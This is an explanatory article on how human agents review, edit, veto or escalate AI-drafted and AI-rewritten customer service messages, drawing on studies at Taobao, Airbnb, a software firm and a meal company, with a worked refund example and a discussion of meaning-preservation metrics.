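# Human review of machine-written customer messages: editing, vetoing and tailoring text before it is sent

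## What can a human agent do to machine-written text before a customer sees it?

Customer service agents help customers with problems such as an undelivered parcel, a bill that looks wrong or a program that will not start. Many agents now answer in writing, by email or chat. Since about 2020, companies have given agents software built on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can produce fluent new text. The software proposes a message, called a draft, and the agent decides what to do with it. Similar software can also change an existing message, and the changed version is called a rewrite.

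In prior review, a person must approve each message before it reaches the customer. A program talks to the customer by itself in later intervention, but a person can take over the conversation. Vendors often sell such programs as "AI agents", but "autonomous system" is clearer because the people who handle customer messages are also called agents.

### From the customer's question to the sent reply

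*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how human agents used machine-written drafts in early 2024 on Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba. Only the agent saw the draft, and could send it unchanged with one click, copy it into the chat box and edit it, or ignore it and type a reply. A customer asking why an exchange was taking so long, for example, first reached a chatbot, which looked up the order history and offered solutions from a fixed list. If none of them helped, the customer could go on to a human agent in the same chat window. Beside the conversation, the agent had the customer's contact details, orders and earlier conversations, a library of set replies to search by keyword, and the draft. Alibaba's Qwen language models wrote the draft after extra training on Taobao's own chats and order details. Its two lines gave a diagnosis,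 such as the state of the exchange request, and a next step, such as speeding up the exchange.

A language model does not contain the details of a particular order or the current rules on returns, so the software first searches the company's records and gives the model the results along with the customer's message. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Airbnb's software searches customer guides, internal policies, the status of the reservation and past cases, and then shows the agent two candidate replies side by side (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Agent-in-the-Loop*). According to *About auto assist*, Zendesk's customer-support software gives priority to written procedures and help articles, and uses similar solved cases where those are missing. It also uses internal notes that staff have left on the case, so an agent has to watch for remarks that were not meant for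 the customer.

Companies that use Zendesk can set the software to score each draft and show agents only those above a threshold. The score reflects whether the draft is based on retrieved knowledge, answers the question and avoids invented information. A draft that passes appears where the agent would otherwise type. Once the agent approves it, the message goes out under the agent's name, and the customer does not learn that software wrote it.

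Companies also keep records of agents' work and its results. Zendesk's *Using auto assist to solve tickets* tells agents that approved replies and actions appear in the case's event log. Alibaba logged response times, typing times, customer ratings and repeat contact, defined as a customer returning with the same problem within three days. Airbnb collected more from its agents, asking them which of the two candidate replies was better and by how much, whether they used it and why, which retrieved documents were relevant, and what was missing. A human expert and a second model compared those answers with what the agent had sent, and the company used the answers to retrain its models.

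### The four powers

An agent with a draft on the screen can send it unchanged, edit it, veto it or pass the case on. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person overseeing a machine reduces risk only if they have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions (including the ability to keep their attention on the task), and the intention to do the job. A choice that only seems to change the outcome is a "pseudo-option", like a stop button that does not work. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, similarly asks whether a person involved in automated hiring has the "authority, discretion and competence" to alter a decision before it applies. Chat replies are legally different from hiring decisions, but the test applies well to them too.

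**Sending the text unchanged** takes one click, but the agent vouches for every statement in it and so needs to know whether each is true. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) gives an example from a business software company, in which a customer cannot track employees' hours during business trips. If the customer has the premium version, something is broken and the agent should find out what. The standard version lacks the feature, so the answer is to upgrade. Either draft would read well, and the agent can't tell which is right without knowing which version the customer has. The agent also needs permission to make any promise in the text.

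Agents cannot always see what they need to check a draft. In Zendesk's product, an agent needs permission to see a draft's source, and some kinds of source never appear. The software can also draw on restricted articles that the agent cannot open. Agents also cannot preview an attachment to a stored reply before they approve it and the attachment is sent. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills*, a case study from October 2026, describes a system that addresses part of this problem. It reads the case and gives the support specialist step-by-step guidance, with word-for-word passages from the company's knowledge base as evidence.

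**Editing** requires the agent to notice what is wrong or missing and to be allowed to change the proposed wording. In a training story from Salesforce, another vendor, an agent adds a detail about the company's installation policy before sending. SupportLogic's *Resolve Assist* offers tools that translate a text or make it more empathetic, formal or concise. Their rewrites can change the meaning as well as the tone, so each one needs its own check. Editing may also be limited to the text. Zendesk lets an agent remove a proposed action but not change it, so an agent who thinks a refund is for the wrong amount has to remove it and handle the refund manually.

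**A veto** leaves the customer without an answer, so the agent must know the answer or where to find it, and have time to write it. The employer's permission matters at least as much. Partnership on AI's *Major Themes and Findings* describes two groups of frontline workers who had both noticed what they took to be software errors. One group was free to act on its own judgement in calls and chats. An agent without that freedom cannot really veto a message.

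**Passing the case on**, or escalation, means handing it to a supervisor or to someone with different knowledge or powers. The agent has to recognise the limits of their competence, know who can decide, and have a colleague available to take the case. If no one is available, the agent has only the other three choices.

### From templates to systems that reply alone

Reviewing full drafts before they are sent is one of several arrangements, which differ in when a person reads the text.

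| Arrangement | Origin of the text | When a person checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | Staff write it in advance | Once, when writing it; the agent then picks and adapts |
| Suggested replies | Software offers a few short replies | Before sending: the agent picks one |
| Full drafts under prior review | A model writes the whole reply | Before sending: the agent reads it |
| Approval by a supervisor | An agent or a model | Before sending: a second person reads it |
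| Later intervention | An autonomous system | After sending, if someone or some alarm notices trouble |
| No review | An autonomous system | Not during the conversation |

Agents first worked from templates, and later tools drew suggested replies from old conversations. Packt's *Speeding up chat with Einstein Reply Recommendations* describes a Salesforce feature that built them from a company's past chat transcripts. Agents used these much like the snippets that staff used to write by hand. The assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT and reached most of its users in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. It wrote suggestions to fit the conversation and added links to technical documents. When it had too little training data for a situation, it offered nothing, and agents answered on their own. Zendesk's current product proposes whole replies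 together with actions such as refunds.

Someone with authority could check a template once, at leisure, for every customer who would receive it. A generated draft is new each time, so the agent has to check it just before sending. A company can also require a supervisor's approval for costly promises or for new staff, though this takes a second reader's time. ServiceNow, also a software vendor, gives related advice, suggesting that companies let trusted agents use the suggestions freely and restrict newer agents.

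In 2024, Alibaba moved part of its work from review before sending to intervention afterwards. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous system that handled standard problems, fewer than a tenth of all chats, with a designated worker watching each one. An algorithm flagged chats that seemed likely to fail, and workers could also step in on their own judgement. A worker who stepped in took over and finished the chat. Workers could not recall a message the customer had already read, which is the main disadvantage compared with review before sending, even if the arrangement is faster.

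Some companies automate in stages. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company T-Tech did this. At first the software only recorded what staff did. Then a seven-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2.5 family proposed each next step. Steps with no effect on the customer could run automatically, but sending a message counted as critical and needed a person's approval. In the last stage, a second model, the critic, gives every critical step a score between 0 and 1. The software carries out the step if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise hands control to a person. The company sets the threshold so that staff would have accepted more than a target share of the automatic steps, for example 0.9. At that setting, staff might have refused almost one in ten of the steps that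 run automatically. For a time a person still had to approve the closing of each case, but by then some of its messages had been sent without any staff member reading them.

### What the person is there for

Companies and regulators give several reasons for keeping a person in such a process, and these are easy to confuse. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine for lawmakers alone, including protecting people's dignity, slowing a process down and preserving jobs. Four purposes matter most for customer messages.

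A human agent can catch errors, such as a wrong refund period, and use context that the model lacks. Crootof and colleagues give a medical example in which a risk calculation assumes blood transfusions are available, which is sound for most patients but useless for one whose religion forbids them. In a support centre, a draft might correctly promise a replacement within ten days when the customer said on the phone yesterday that they need it for a wedding on Saturday. The agent can also adjust the tone, since an accurate reply can still be too breezy for someone who is angry or bereaved. Review also provides accountability, because a named person has approved the message and can answer for it.

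A review arrangement can serve one of these purposes and fail another. An agent who approves each draft within a second gives the customer a named person to hold responsible but catches no errors. One who softens every opening line but never opens the order record improves the tone and misses a wrong refund period. A supervisor who reads only the final text may spot a breach of policy but doesn't know about the wedding. When a customer asks Zendesk's autonomous system for a person, the conversation can go to an agent who works from drafts. Zendesk reasons that the customer still reaches a person, because an agent reviews the answers and sends them under their own name. This makes the agent accountable, but whether the customer also gets the agent's judgement depends on how closely the agent reads.

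Holding a person accountable can even keep an organization from fixing what caused an error. Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision of the American destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. A confusing navigation system had let the crew transfer steering control without knowing it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system that kept much of what had caused the accident.

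Requiring agents to approve machine-written drafts protects customers only if the agents stop the bad ones. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, makes them less likely to do so. Vendors tend to assume that approval is enough. Zendesk, for example, says in its advice on testing new procedures with live customers that there is "little risk" because an agent must approve each suggestion.

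### The conditions in which agents review

Agents can rarely give one draft their full attention. Ni and colleagues report that Taobao agents in early 2024 were handling 2.68 chats on average when a conversation began. A chat lasted 466 seconds on average, and the agent spent 181 of those on other customers. An agent who comes back to a draft must first recall whose order it concerns. Agents have more time with email and slower messaging; the Airbnb agents had hours to reply.

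Pay often rewards speed. Taobao's workers earned a sum per chat, multiplied by a coefficient for quality. If an agent spends thirty more seconds checking each chat, that adds about a tenth to the 285 seconds the agent gives it. If the agent's time limits the number of chats, the quality coefficient must also rise by about a tenth for the agent to break even. For chats that the autonomous system could handle, Wang and colleagues describe pay that depended on volume, no matter who resolved the problem, so stepping in earned the worker nothing extra.

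The software company in *Generative AI at Work* measured average handling time, the share of problems solved and customers' willingness to recommend the agent. Managers there estimated that bonuses, mostly for chats per hour and problems solved, made up 20 to 40 percent of take-home pay. Many of the agents worked for outside contractors, most of them in the Philippines. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60 percent of contact-centre agents leave each year, so many of the people judging drafts are new to the products involved.

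Software may also be grading the reviewer. In *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed call centres in British telecoms and finance, where 81.3 percent of respondents had their voices constantly recorded, typically with automated analysis of sentiment. Union representatives told them that the scores could change variable pay by up to 40 percent. The survey covered telephone calls, but an agent whose written replies are scored in a similar way has a reason to keep the machine's phrasing even when plainer words would serve the customer better.

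Finally, agents often lack the authority to grant what the customer needs. Taobao's agents followed decision trees with set responses and recommended actions, and had to get approval for a proposed solution from the seller or an internal system. Chats therefore lasted minutes, even though agents identified the problem in about 36 seconds on average. If a draft promises a refund that hasn't been approved, such an agent can't send it without exceeding their authority, and correcting it means telling the customer to wait.

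## How does software rewrite a message, and which changes need checking?

Agents often type a reply in a hurry and want software to make it politer, shorter or easier to read, rather than write a new one. Researchers call this text style transfer, which *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) defines as changing a text to fit a given style while keeping its content. Style and content aren't always easy to separate, though. For example, software can't turn "we have lost your parcel" into good news without making it false. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) also use the word "attribute" in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, because turning a negative text positive changes part of its meaning.

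Researchers usually judge a rewrite on whether the style changed, whether the content stayed the same, and whether the result reads well. Whether the content stayed the same matters most for a customer message, and is also the hardest to test.

### How the model gets its instructions

Some earlier systems replaced words typical of one style with words typical of another. A large language model needs only a written instruction, called a prompt, to rewrite a message. *A Recipe For Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models* (2021) used prompts that contained sample rewrites in unrelated styles, such as "more scary" and "more flowery", followed by a new text and the style wanted. The same samples could be used for almost any style.

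In a support tool, a button marked "friendlier" might send the model the agent's note with an instruction such as "Make this warmer and keep every amount, date and condition." The model then writes a new text, one word or part of a word at a time. Even with that instruction, an amount or a word like "may" appears in the new text only if the model writes it again.

Shortening and simplifying carry an extra risk because they remove content. Human editors can also lose the main idea when they cut heavily. In *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022), people compared news sentences with versions that professional editors had written for the simplest reading level. In 43 percent of the pairs, the simpler sentence had lost the main idea. Those sentences were on average about half as long as the originals.

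### A refused refund, rewritten

Suppose that Maya wants to return a coat because it is too small. She bought it 45 days ago, and the shop gives refunds for 30. The agent has asked a manager to approve a store credit but has had no answer yet, and types this note:

> You can't have a refund because you bought the coat 45 days ago and the limit is 30. We may give you a £40 credit by 14 June if you send it back unworn. The credit expires after six months.

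The software offers a warmer rewrite:

> Hi Maya, thank you for getting in touch. I'm so sorry the coat didn't fit! You bought it 45 days ago, which is just outside our 30-day refund period. The good news is that we will give you a £40 credit by 14 June if you send it back unworn. You'll have six months to spend it.

| The note | The rewrite | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| No greeting | "Hi Maya, thank you for getting in touch" | Harmless |
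| "The credit expires after six months" | "You'll have six months to spend it" | Harmless, as the limit is the same |
| No apology | "I'm so sorry the coat didn't fit!" | Tone; it matches what Maya wrote |
| "No refund" | "just outside our 30-day refund period" | Tone, but Maya has to work out the refusal, and "just" invites her to ask for an exception |
| "We may give you" | "The good news is that we will give you" | Commitment: the shop promises a credit that nobody has approved |

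An agent who likes most of the rewrite can **edit** it. The middle might become: "I'm afraid we can't refund it, because you bought it 45 days ago and our limit is 30. I've asked my manager to approve a £40 credit, which we could give you by 14 June if you send the coat back unworn." Mentioning the manager explains why the credit is uncertain, so the offer sounds less grudging than it would with only "may".

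If the manager often turns such requests down, even a careful mention of £40 could raise false hopes. The agent might then **veto** the rewrite and replace it with a message that promises only what the agent can do: "Hi Maya, we can't refund the coat, because you bought it 45 days ago and our limit is 30. I've asked my manager what else we can offer, and I'll write to you by Thursday."

A **tailored** version uses information that is in neither the note nor the rewrite. Say Maya mentioned last week that she is abroad until 16 June. Even with "may" restored, the offer doesn't help her, because she can't post the coat in time. The agent could write: "Hi Maya, I'm sorry the coat didn't fit. We can't refund it after 30 days, but I've asked my manager to approve a £40 credit. As you're away until 16 June, I've also asked if you can have more time to send it back. Please keep the coat unworn, and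 I'll write by Thursday about both. Any credit would last six months." The agent has to ask for the extra time before sending the message, or the message would be untrue.

Models can change how certain a sentence sounds, for example by replacing "may" with "will". Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase or restyle single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. Depending on the model and task, 12.5 to 75 percent of the rewrites expressed more or less certainty than the original. Most models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. One radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for what the scan showed, but the paraphrase gave it as the cause.

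Telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the same certainty helped only partly. For paraphrases of scientific findings, the share with altered certainty fell from 51 to 40 percent. The instruction about certainty mostly balanced the errors, so that models understated certainty about as often as they overstated it. Larger models did not reliably do better. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the study did not include customer messages, so the percentages may not apply to a support centre. Still, an agent shouldn't assume that writing "keep the meaning" in the prompt will prevent these changes.

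A model asked to correct only the grammar can still change a text's conclusion. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models from 2025 a set of student essays on self-driving cars. One student had written that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps" America was not ready. Claude Haiku's grammar edit dropped the "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

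### Testing whether the meaning survived

The tests that are easiest to run give a **similarity score**. Some count the words two texts share, while others, such as BERTScore, turn the texts into lists of numbers that represent meaning and compare those. Any change of style or content lowers the score. *Implementing Long Text Style Transfer with LLMs* (2025) notes that an unchanged text therefore gets the best mark for preserved meaning. In Maya's case, the greeting and the apology would probably lower the score more than the one word that commits the shop to £40.

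Pauli and colleagues built a test set of 500 rewrites to expose this weakness. For each original, they made one rewrite that changed the style strongly but kept the content intact, and another that changed the style less but contained a planted error. They compared automatic scores with people's ratings of how well each rewrite kept the content, using a correlation where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. BERTScore scored 0.11, and another common similarity measure scored 0.01. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, told which style change to expect and prompted to grade the content, scored 0.82.

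On older collections of rewrites, BERTScore had looked fine, averaging 0.69 against 0.64 for the Llama model. Pauli and colleagues suspect that the good rewrites in those collections happened to resemble their originals. The scores also tend to be too high, which is the riskier error. For simplified legal sentences, *JUDGEBERT* (2025) found that BERTScore rated meaning preservation higher than human judges did in 82 percent of cases. The scores are also poor at detecting an altered figure or date, according to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), and *MindCopilot* (2026) makes the same point about a deleted "some studies suggest".

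An **entailment check** comes closer to what a reviewer needs. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Maya's note does not entail the rewrite, because "we may give you a credit" doesn't guarantee one, so the check should catch the new promise. But if the rewrite had left out the six-month limit, it would pass this check, because the note would still support everything that remained. To catch the omission, a reviewer would also need to check whether the rewrite entails the note. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) uses the mutual implication score, which works in both directions.

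A strict two-way check, however, would also flag "I'm so sorry", which the note doesn't imply. Loosening the check to allow apologies may let "will" through as well. Both kinds of test compare the rewrite only with the note, so if the agent typed 14 June when the manager had said 14 July, a faithful rewrite would pass with the wrong date.

**Human judgement** is the usual standard for the other tests, but people agree only when the change is obvious. Pauli and colleagues planted errors such as changing the Brazilian president to the Brazilian first lady, and their raters' agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was about 0.25 when Belem and colleagues asked people which of two texts sounded more certain. An agent may therefore read "we should be able to credit you" as a hope while Maya reads it as a promise. It is safer to state what has to happen before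 she can be credited.

Developers now often combine the methods. *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026) describes a model for rewriting short texts. Its developers had people judge sample rewrites, then adjusted a grading guide for GPT-5 until the model's scores tracked the human judgments. The guide scores meaning, invented content and tone separately, which at least keeps a pleasant tone from making up for a false statement.

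### The errors to look for

Devaraj and colleagues sort errors in simplified text into insertions, deletions and substitutions. These categories describe changes to the words, but a reviewer of customer messages also has to consider how a change would affect the customer or the company, so a slightly finer list is more useful.

| Error | In Maya's case | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "The larger size is back in stock" | The stock record |
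| Altered amount or date | £40 becomes £50 | The note and the order |
| New promise | "May" becomes "will" | Whoever has to approve it |
| Dropped condition | "Unworn" disappears | The returns policy |
| Omitted warning | The six-month limit disappears | The terms of the credit |
| Unsuitable sympathy | "We're so sorry for our mistake", when Maya chose the size | Maya's own message |

Dropping a condition can do as much damage as adding a promise. Devaraj and colleagues cite a licence that let people add certain cover texts to the list "in the Modified Version" of a document. The simplified sentence left out those four words, so it seemed to allow a change to the original that the licence forbade. Similarly, a rewrite that drops "unworn" offers Maya £40 for a coat she has worn all month.

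Reviewers need to check for added sympathy as well as factual errors. In the essays on self-driving cars, Abdulhai and colleagues found that the models' general revisions used 37 to 54 percent more positive words and 17 to 53 percent more words associated with trust. The students' own revisions usually changed each kind of emotional language by less than 5 percent. Words like these can make a refusal sound like good news, and an apology for "our mistake" may admit a fault that the company disputes.

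### Why omissions are harder to see

If a rewrite says that a credit lasts six months and then that it never expires, a careful reader can spot the problem from the message alone. If the rewrite drops the time limit, the message still reads well, and only someone who knows the note or the policy can tell that something is missing. *HAD* (2025), a classification of model errors, even counts an error as an omission only if the remaining text is coherent. Smooth prose makes omissions harder to catch, because an abrupt jump might have prompted the agent to look back at the note.

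In experiments, models checking text noticed additions much more often than omissions. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers, some with wrong answers added and others with right ones removed. They caught 71 to 86 percent of the additions but only 10 to 15 percent of the omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight ways of having a GPT model check medical notes against consultation transcripts. Given a correct note and a flawed version of it, the model gave the flawed version the lower score 79 to 94 percent of the time if something had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time if something had been left out. Guessing would give 50 percent.

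Fox and colleagues got better results by having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Their most sensitive version still missed most of the notes with omissions, flagging only 37 percent of them, and it also flagged 6 percent of the correct notes.

People may not fail in quite the same way. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors checking drafted replies to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they missed many of both. The listing method still suits people too, because looking for particular items is easier than wondering whether anything is missing. Before reading the rewrite, the agent can list what must be in it: no refund, £40, 14 June, not yet approved, unworn, six months.

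### Softening the customer's message

Software can also rewrite messages on their way to the agent. Reading abuse all day is exhausting, and *ProxyLLM* (Jo and Seo, 2024) describes a Chrome extension of the same name designed to spare agents some of it. The demonstration version worked in Gmail. When an agent opens a customer's email, the extension hides the text while a simple program scores its sentiment from −1 to 1. If the score is negative, a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters rewrites the message, and the agent sees the new version instead.

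Agents can choose between "original", "neutral" and "positive" settings or write their own instruction. The basic prompt is to "Change this text content to be more polite". The neutral setting removes emotional and subjective elements, while the positive one adds optimism. Both also require the model to preserve the original meaning, but the two demands conflict in a complaint, where the customer's anger about a third failed delivery, for example, is part of the meaning.

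The evaluation covered ten negative enquiries that Jo and Seo wrote themselves. Three commercial models of the time scored each enquiry before and after the positive rewrite. GPT-4o-mini's average score rose from −0.48 to 0.28, Claude Sonnet's from −0.66 to 0.24 and Gemini's from −0.6 to 0.18. The simple sentiment program scored the rewrites much higher, at 0.83, so it seems a poor guide to how positive they were. The later paper, *ProxyLLM* (Jo and Seo, 2025), reports the same scores for a version of Llama with extra training on sentiment.

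These results show that the model can change the tone of a message. Jo and Seo did not test whether the model kept order numbers, deadlines or requests unchanged. No customer service agents took part, so it is unknown whether the tool reduces stress.

A customer might write, "This is the third time I've written. If the money isn't back by Friday, I'm going to my bank." Software might turn this into "I'd be grateful for an update on my refund when you have a moment." An agent who sees only the polite version won't know that two earlier messages didn't resolve the problem, that there is a deadline, or that the customer may dispute the payment through the bank. A cheerful reply could make things much worse. If a drafting model also works from the polite version, its draft will have the same gaps as the message the agent checks it against.

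An agent needs the original message to check the softened version. ProxyLLM leaves the customer's email unchanged, so the agent can go back to it, but an agent who has to read every original gets little protection from the insults. A company could soften only insults and leave deadlines, threats and descriptions of harm word for word. It would then need to test whether the software can tell insults from the content it must preserve, since customers often put their worst language and most urgent facts in the same sentence.

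Care-Pilot, an assistant also built on a language model, avoids this problem because it leaves the customer's message alone. The agent reads what the customer wrote, and the software adds a supportive message like one a nearby colleague might offer, which agents who work from home often lack. Its designers compared 665 support messages, some by people and some by Care-Pilot, and 143 service workers judged the software's empathy more sincere and more useful than that of the human writers. Twenty workers then tried it with simulated rude clients. They said that it helped them steer away from negative thoughts and see the client as a person, but that it could not replace colleagues who had been through the same thing. The study did not measure whether customers got better answers, but an agent using Care-Pilot can compare a draft with the customer's own words.

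## Do agents serve customers better when they have drafts they can edit or refuse?

Agents reply faster when they have drafts, according to three large field studies with data from 2020 to 2024. The results on customer satisfaction are less consistent, and none of the studies clearly shows that drafts get more problems solved. New agents seem to gain the most. Drafts may also make the best agents slightly worse, but the evidence for that is weaker than the published figures suggest.

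### How the studies compared agents

Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 5,172 agents at the business software company, 1,636 of whom got its GPT-3 assistant during the study, though not by random assignment. Agents first had to attend a three-hour online training session, which only two people taught, and the contract limited the number of users. Managers sent teammates to different sessions to avoid long waits for customers, so close colleagues started at different times.

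The researchers compared the change in each agent's results after the training with the change over the same months among agents who did not have the assistant. This method, called difference-in-differences, accounts for lasting differences between agents, which matters because future users of the assistant solved 2.0 problems an hour before they had it, against 1.7 for agents who never got it. The method does not account for managers picking people who were about to improve anyway.

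As a check, the researchers replaced the date each agent started using the assistant with the date the first person in the agent's team did, which has less to do with any one agent's performance. The estimated gain was larger. The company had also run a pilot in August 2020, in which it randomly chose about half of some 50 agents to get the assistant. The researchers had no record of who was in the control group, so they compared the 22 agents who got the assistant with other colleagues, and found similar gains in speed.

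Alibaba's experiment on Taobao has a stronger design, because the company chose at random which agents would get drafts. All 5,940 agents had been in the job for less than a year. From 23 January to 19 February 2024, 2,895 of them had drafts and the other 3,045 worked without them. The data, which include the four weeks before the experiment, cover about 2.56 million chats and 390,000 customer ratings. The drafts appeared only at the start of a chat, while the agent was working out what was wrong and proposing a solution.

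The third study took place in 2021 at an American company that delivers prepared meals. The company randomly chose the date on which each chat agent would get an AI assistant from a firm called L.ai (Zhang and Narayandas, 2025, *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*). The first agents got it on 18 January and the last on 29 September. The study compares agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it, whose number fell each month until none were left. The experiment covered 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*.

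### The effect of access and the effect of use

On an average day, Taobao agents who had the assistant used a draft in 28.7 percent of their chats, so there are two effects to measure. The effect of access is the difference between all the agents who had the assistant, including those who ignored it, and all the agents who did not have it. This is roughly what a company can expect when it switches the software on. The effect of use is the difference a draft makes when an agent sends it, edited or not.

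Researchers can't measure the effect of using drafts by comparing chats in which agents used one with chats in which they didn't, because agents choose when to use them. On Taobao, newer agents and those with lower ratings used drafts more, so this comparison would make the drafts look worse than they were.

Random assignment gets around this. Access raised the usage rate by about 25 percentage points and cut the time agents took to identify the problem by about 8 percent. If access made a difference only through use, then going from no use at all to use in every chat would have about four times that effect, or 32 percent. (The published figures are differences in logarithms, and 32 percent on that scale is an actual fall of about 28 percent.)

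The larger number is partly hypothetical, since only 6.2 percent of agents with access used a draft in every chat. It also depends on the assumption that access had no effect on agents who ignored the drafts. The Taobao researchers tested this on the 17.9 percent of agents with access who never used the assistant. As expected, these agents did not get faster at identifying problems, but their ratings rose by an estimated 0.039 points on a five-point scale, almost the same as the 0.042 for everyone with access. With a standard error of 0.030, the estimate for non-users is too uncertain to show whether their ratings really improved. The test therefore supports the result on speed much better than the one on ratings.

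### How often agents edit

When Taobao agents used a draft, they usually sent it as it was. On an average day, they sent an unedited draft in 21.9 percent of chats and an edited one in 7.0 percent. Over the four weeks, unedited sending grew while editing stayed roughly level.

Agents may have learned which drafts they could trust, or they may have started reading less carefully. The usage figures fit both explanations. The drafts were also only two lines long, which left little to edit, so agents working with full-length emails might well edit more.

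The other two studies do not show how much agents edited. At the software company, the vendor counted a suggestion as followed if the agent copied it or typed something very similar, so a lightly edited suggestion counted the same as an untouched one. By that measure, agents followed 38 percent of suggestions on average, with the middle half of the monthly figures between 23 and 50 percent. At the meal company, a suggestion counted as used only if its exact words appeared in the agent's next reply, according to the study's *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*. If an agent changed "How can I help you?" to "What can I do for you?", the suggestion was counted as unused. The usage rates from the three companies are therefore not comparable.

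Agents' use of drafts also depended on things other than the text. At the meal company, they accepted slightly more suggestions with each conversation completed that day, perhaps because they were getting tired. They accepted fewer when a chatbot had just failed to understand the customer. In a survey five months after the Taobao experiment, 66.9 percent of the agents who replied said they tended to follow drafts at busy times. Yet in the experiment, agents used drafts slightly less when they had more chats open at once. The number of open chats is not quite the same as how busy the period is, but a company that wants to know when its agents rely on drafts should check its logs as well as ask the agents.

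Brynjolfsson and colleagues found larger gains among agents who followed more suggestions. Agents in the bottom fifth for following suggestions in their first month still solved about 10 percent more problems an hour than before, while those in the top fifth solved close to 25 percent more. But agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions, so the gap may be partly due to other differences between them.

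### Speed, satisfaction and solved problems

At the software company, access to the assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 0.30, or 15 percent. Part of the gain came from shorter chats, which had averaged 43 minutes and fell by 3.7. Agents also handled more chats at the same time. Quality did not change measurably. Agents had solved 82 percent of problems before they had the assistant, and the estimated increase of 1.3 percentage points could be due to chance. Customers were about as willing to recommend the agent as before.

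The assistant saved the most time on moderately rare problems. Chats about payroll and account access, which made up half of the total, became about 10 percent shorter, while those on less common topics became up to 14 percent shorter. The saving fell to 11 percent for the rarest topics, perhaps because the model had seen few examples. Among topics that were equally common overall, agents' chats became 15 percent shorter on the topics they had met least often and 10 percent shorter on those they had met most often. Drafts thus help agents most with the problems they know least about, where they are also least able to check the drafts.

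The gains on Taobao were much smaller. Access to drafts helped agents identify the problem 3.2 seconds sooner and shortened a chat of nearly eight minutes by 5.7 seconds. The average rating rose by 0.042 points from 3.46, and the share of one- and two-star ratings fell by 1.2 percentage points from 35 percent. If agents had used a draft in every chat, the average rating would have risen by an estimated 0.184 points and the share of low ratings would have fallen by an estimated 5.4 percentage points. Customers rated only about 15 percent of chats, but access to drafts did not change how likely they were to leave a rating.

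The agents replied sooner and wrote more messages for each one the customer sent, but they did not spend less time typing. Customers wrote shorter messages, uploaded fewer pictures and more often just said "yes" or "okay". A customer who has less to explain may give a better rating even if the outcome is the same.

In 38 percent of chats, the customer came back with the same problem within three days. This rate was about the same whether or not agents had access to drafts, and the estimate is precise enough to make a difference of more than about 0.4 percentage points unlikely. The researchers point out that Alibaba's rules on what agents may offer did not change, so agents with drafts still could not give refunds that the rules forbid.

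At the meal company, agents with the assistant answered 22 percent faster. The customer's last message was also more positive, by about 0.45 points on a scale with a maximum of 2, after adjusting for the tone of the first message. A language model that classified the agents' messages found more empathy, information and solutions in them, with the largest increase in empathy. That increase is not very surprising, because L.ai's suggestions followed a set pattern of offering help, apologising, validating the customer's feelings and giving thanks. It shows that agents used the pattern, but doesn't show that they understood the customer better.

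The assistant could also help agents find a solution. When one customer wanted to cancel because of dietary restrictions, it suggested offering a plan with low-fat meals. It could do less about recurring complaints. When another customer repeatedly received the wrong delivery, the assistant could tell the agent that the cause was a new fulfilment centre. The agent offered credits, but the customer replied that this was "not a solution".

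The *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* report that customers' mood improved by about 0.26 points for repeat complaints, 0.41 for cancellations and 0.32 for enquiries in the "other" category. The gap between repeat complaints and the "other" category could easily be chance. Mood may have improved less for repeat complaints, but the Harvard Business School AI Institute goes too far in concluding that it barely improved.

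Faster replies could also backfire with customers who reached an agent only after a chatbot had failed to help them. If the agent answered very quickly, these customers suspected they were still talking to a machine, and their mood was better when the reply took longer. An agent could use the extra seconds to read the draft properly. The company would have to allow for this in its response-time targets, or agents would have a reason to send the draft at once.

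### New agents gain more than experienced ones

At the software company, agents with less than a month in the job solved about 0.7 more problems an hour with the assistant, while those with more than a year solved no more than before. Agents who had the assistant from the start were as productive after two months as agents without it were after more than six. Part of this improvement lasted through software outages, which suggests that some agents had learned from the suggestions.

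The most experienced agents handled each chat slightly faster, but they solved a slightly smaller share of problems and got slightly lower satisfaction scores. Both declines were statistically significant.

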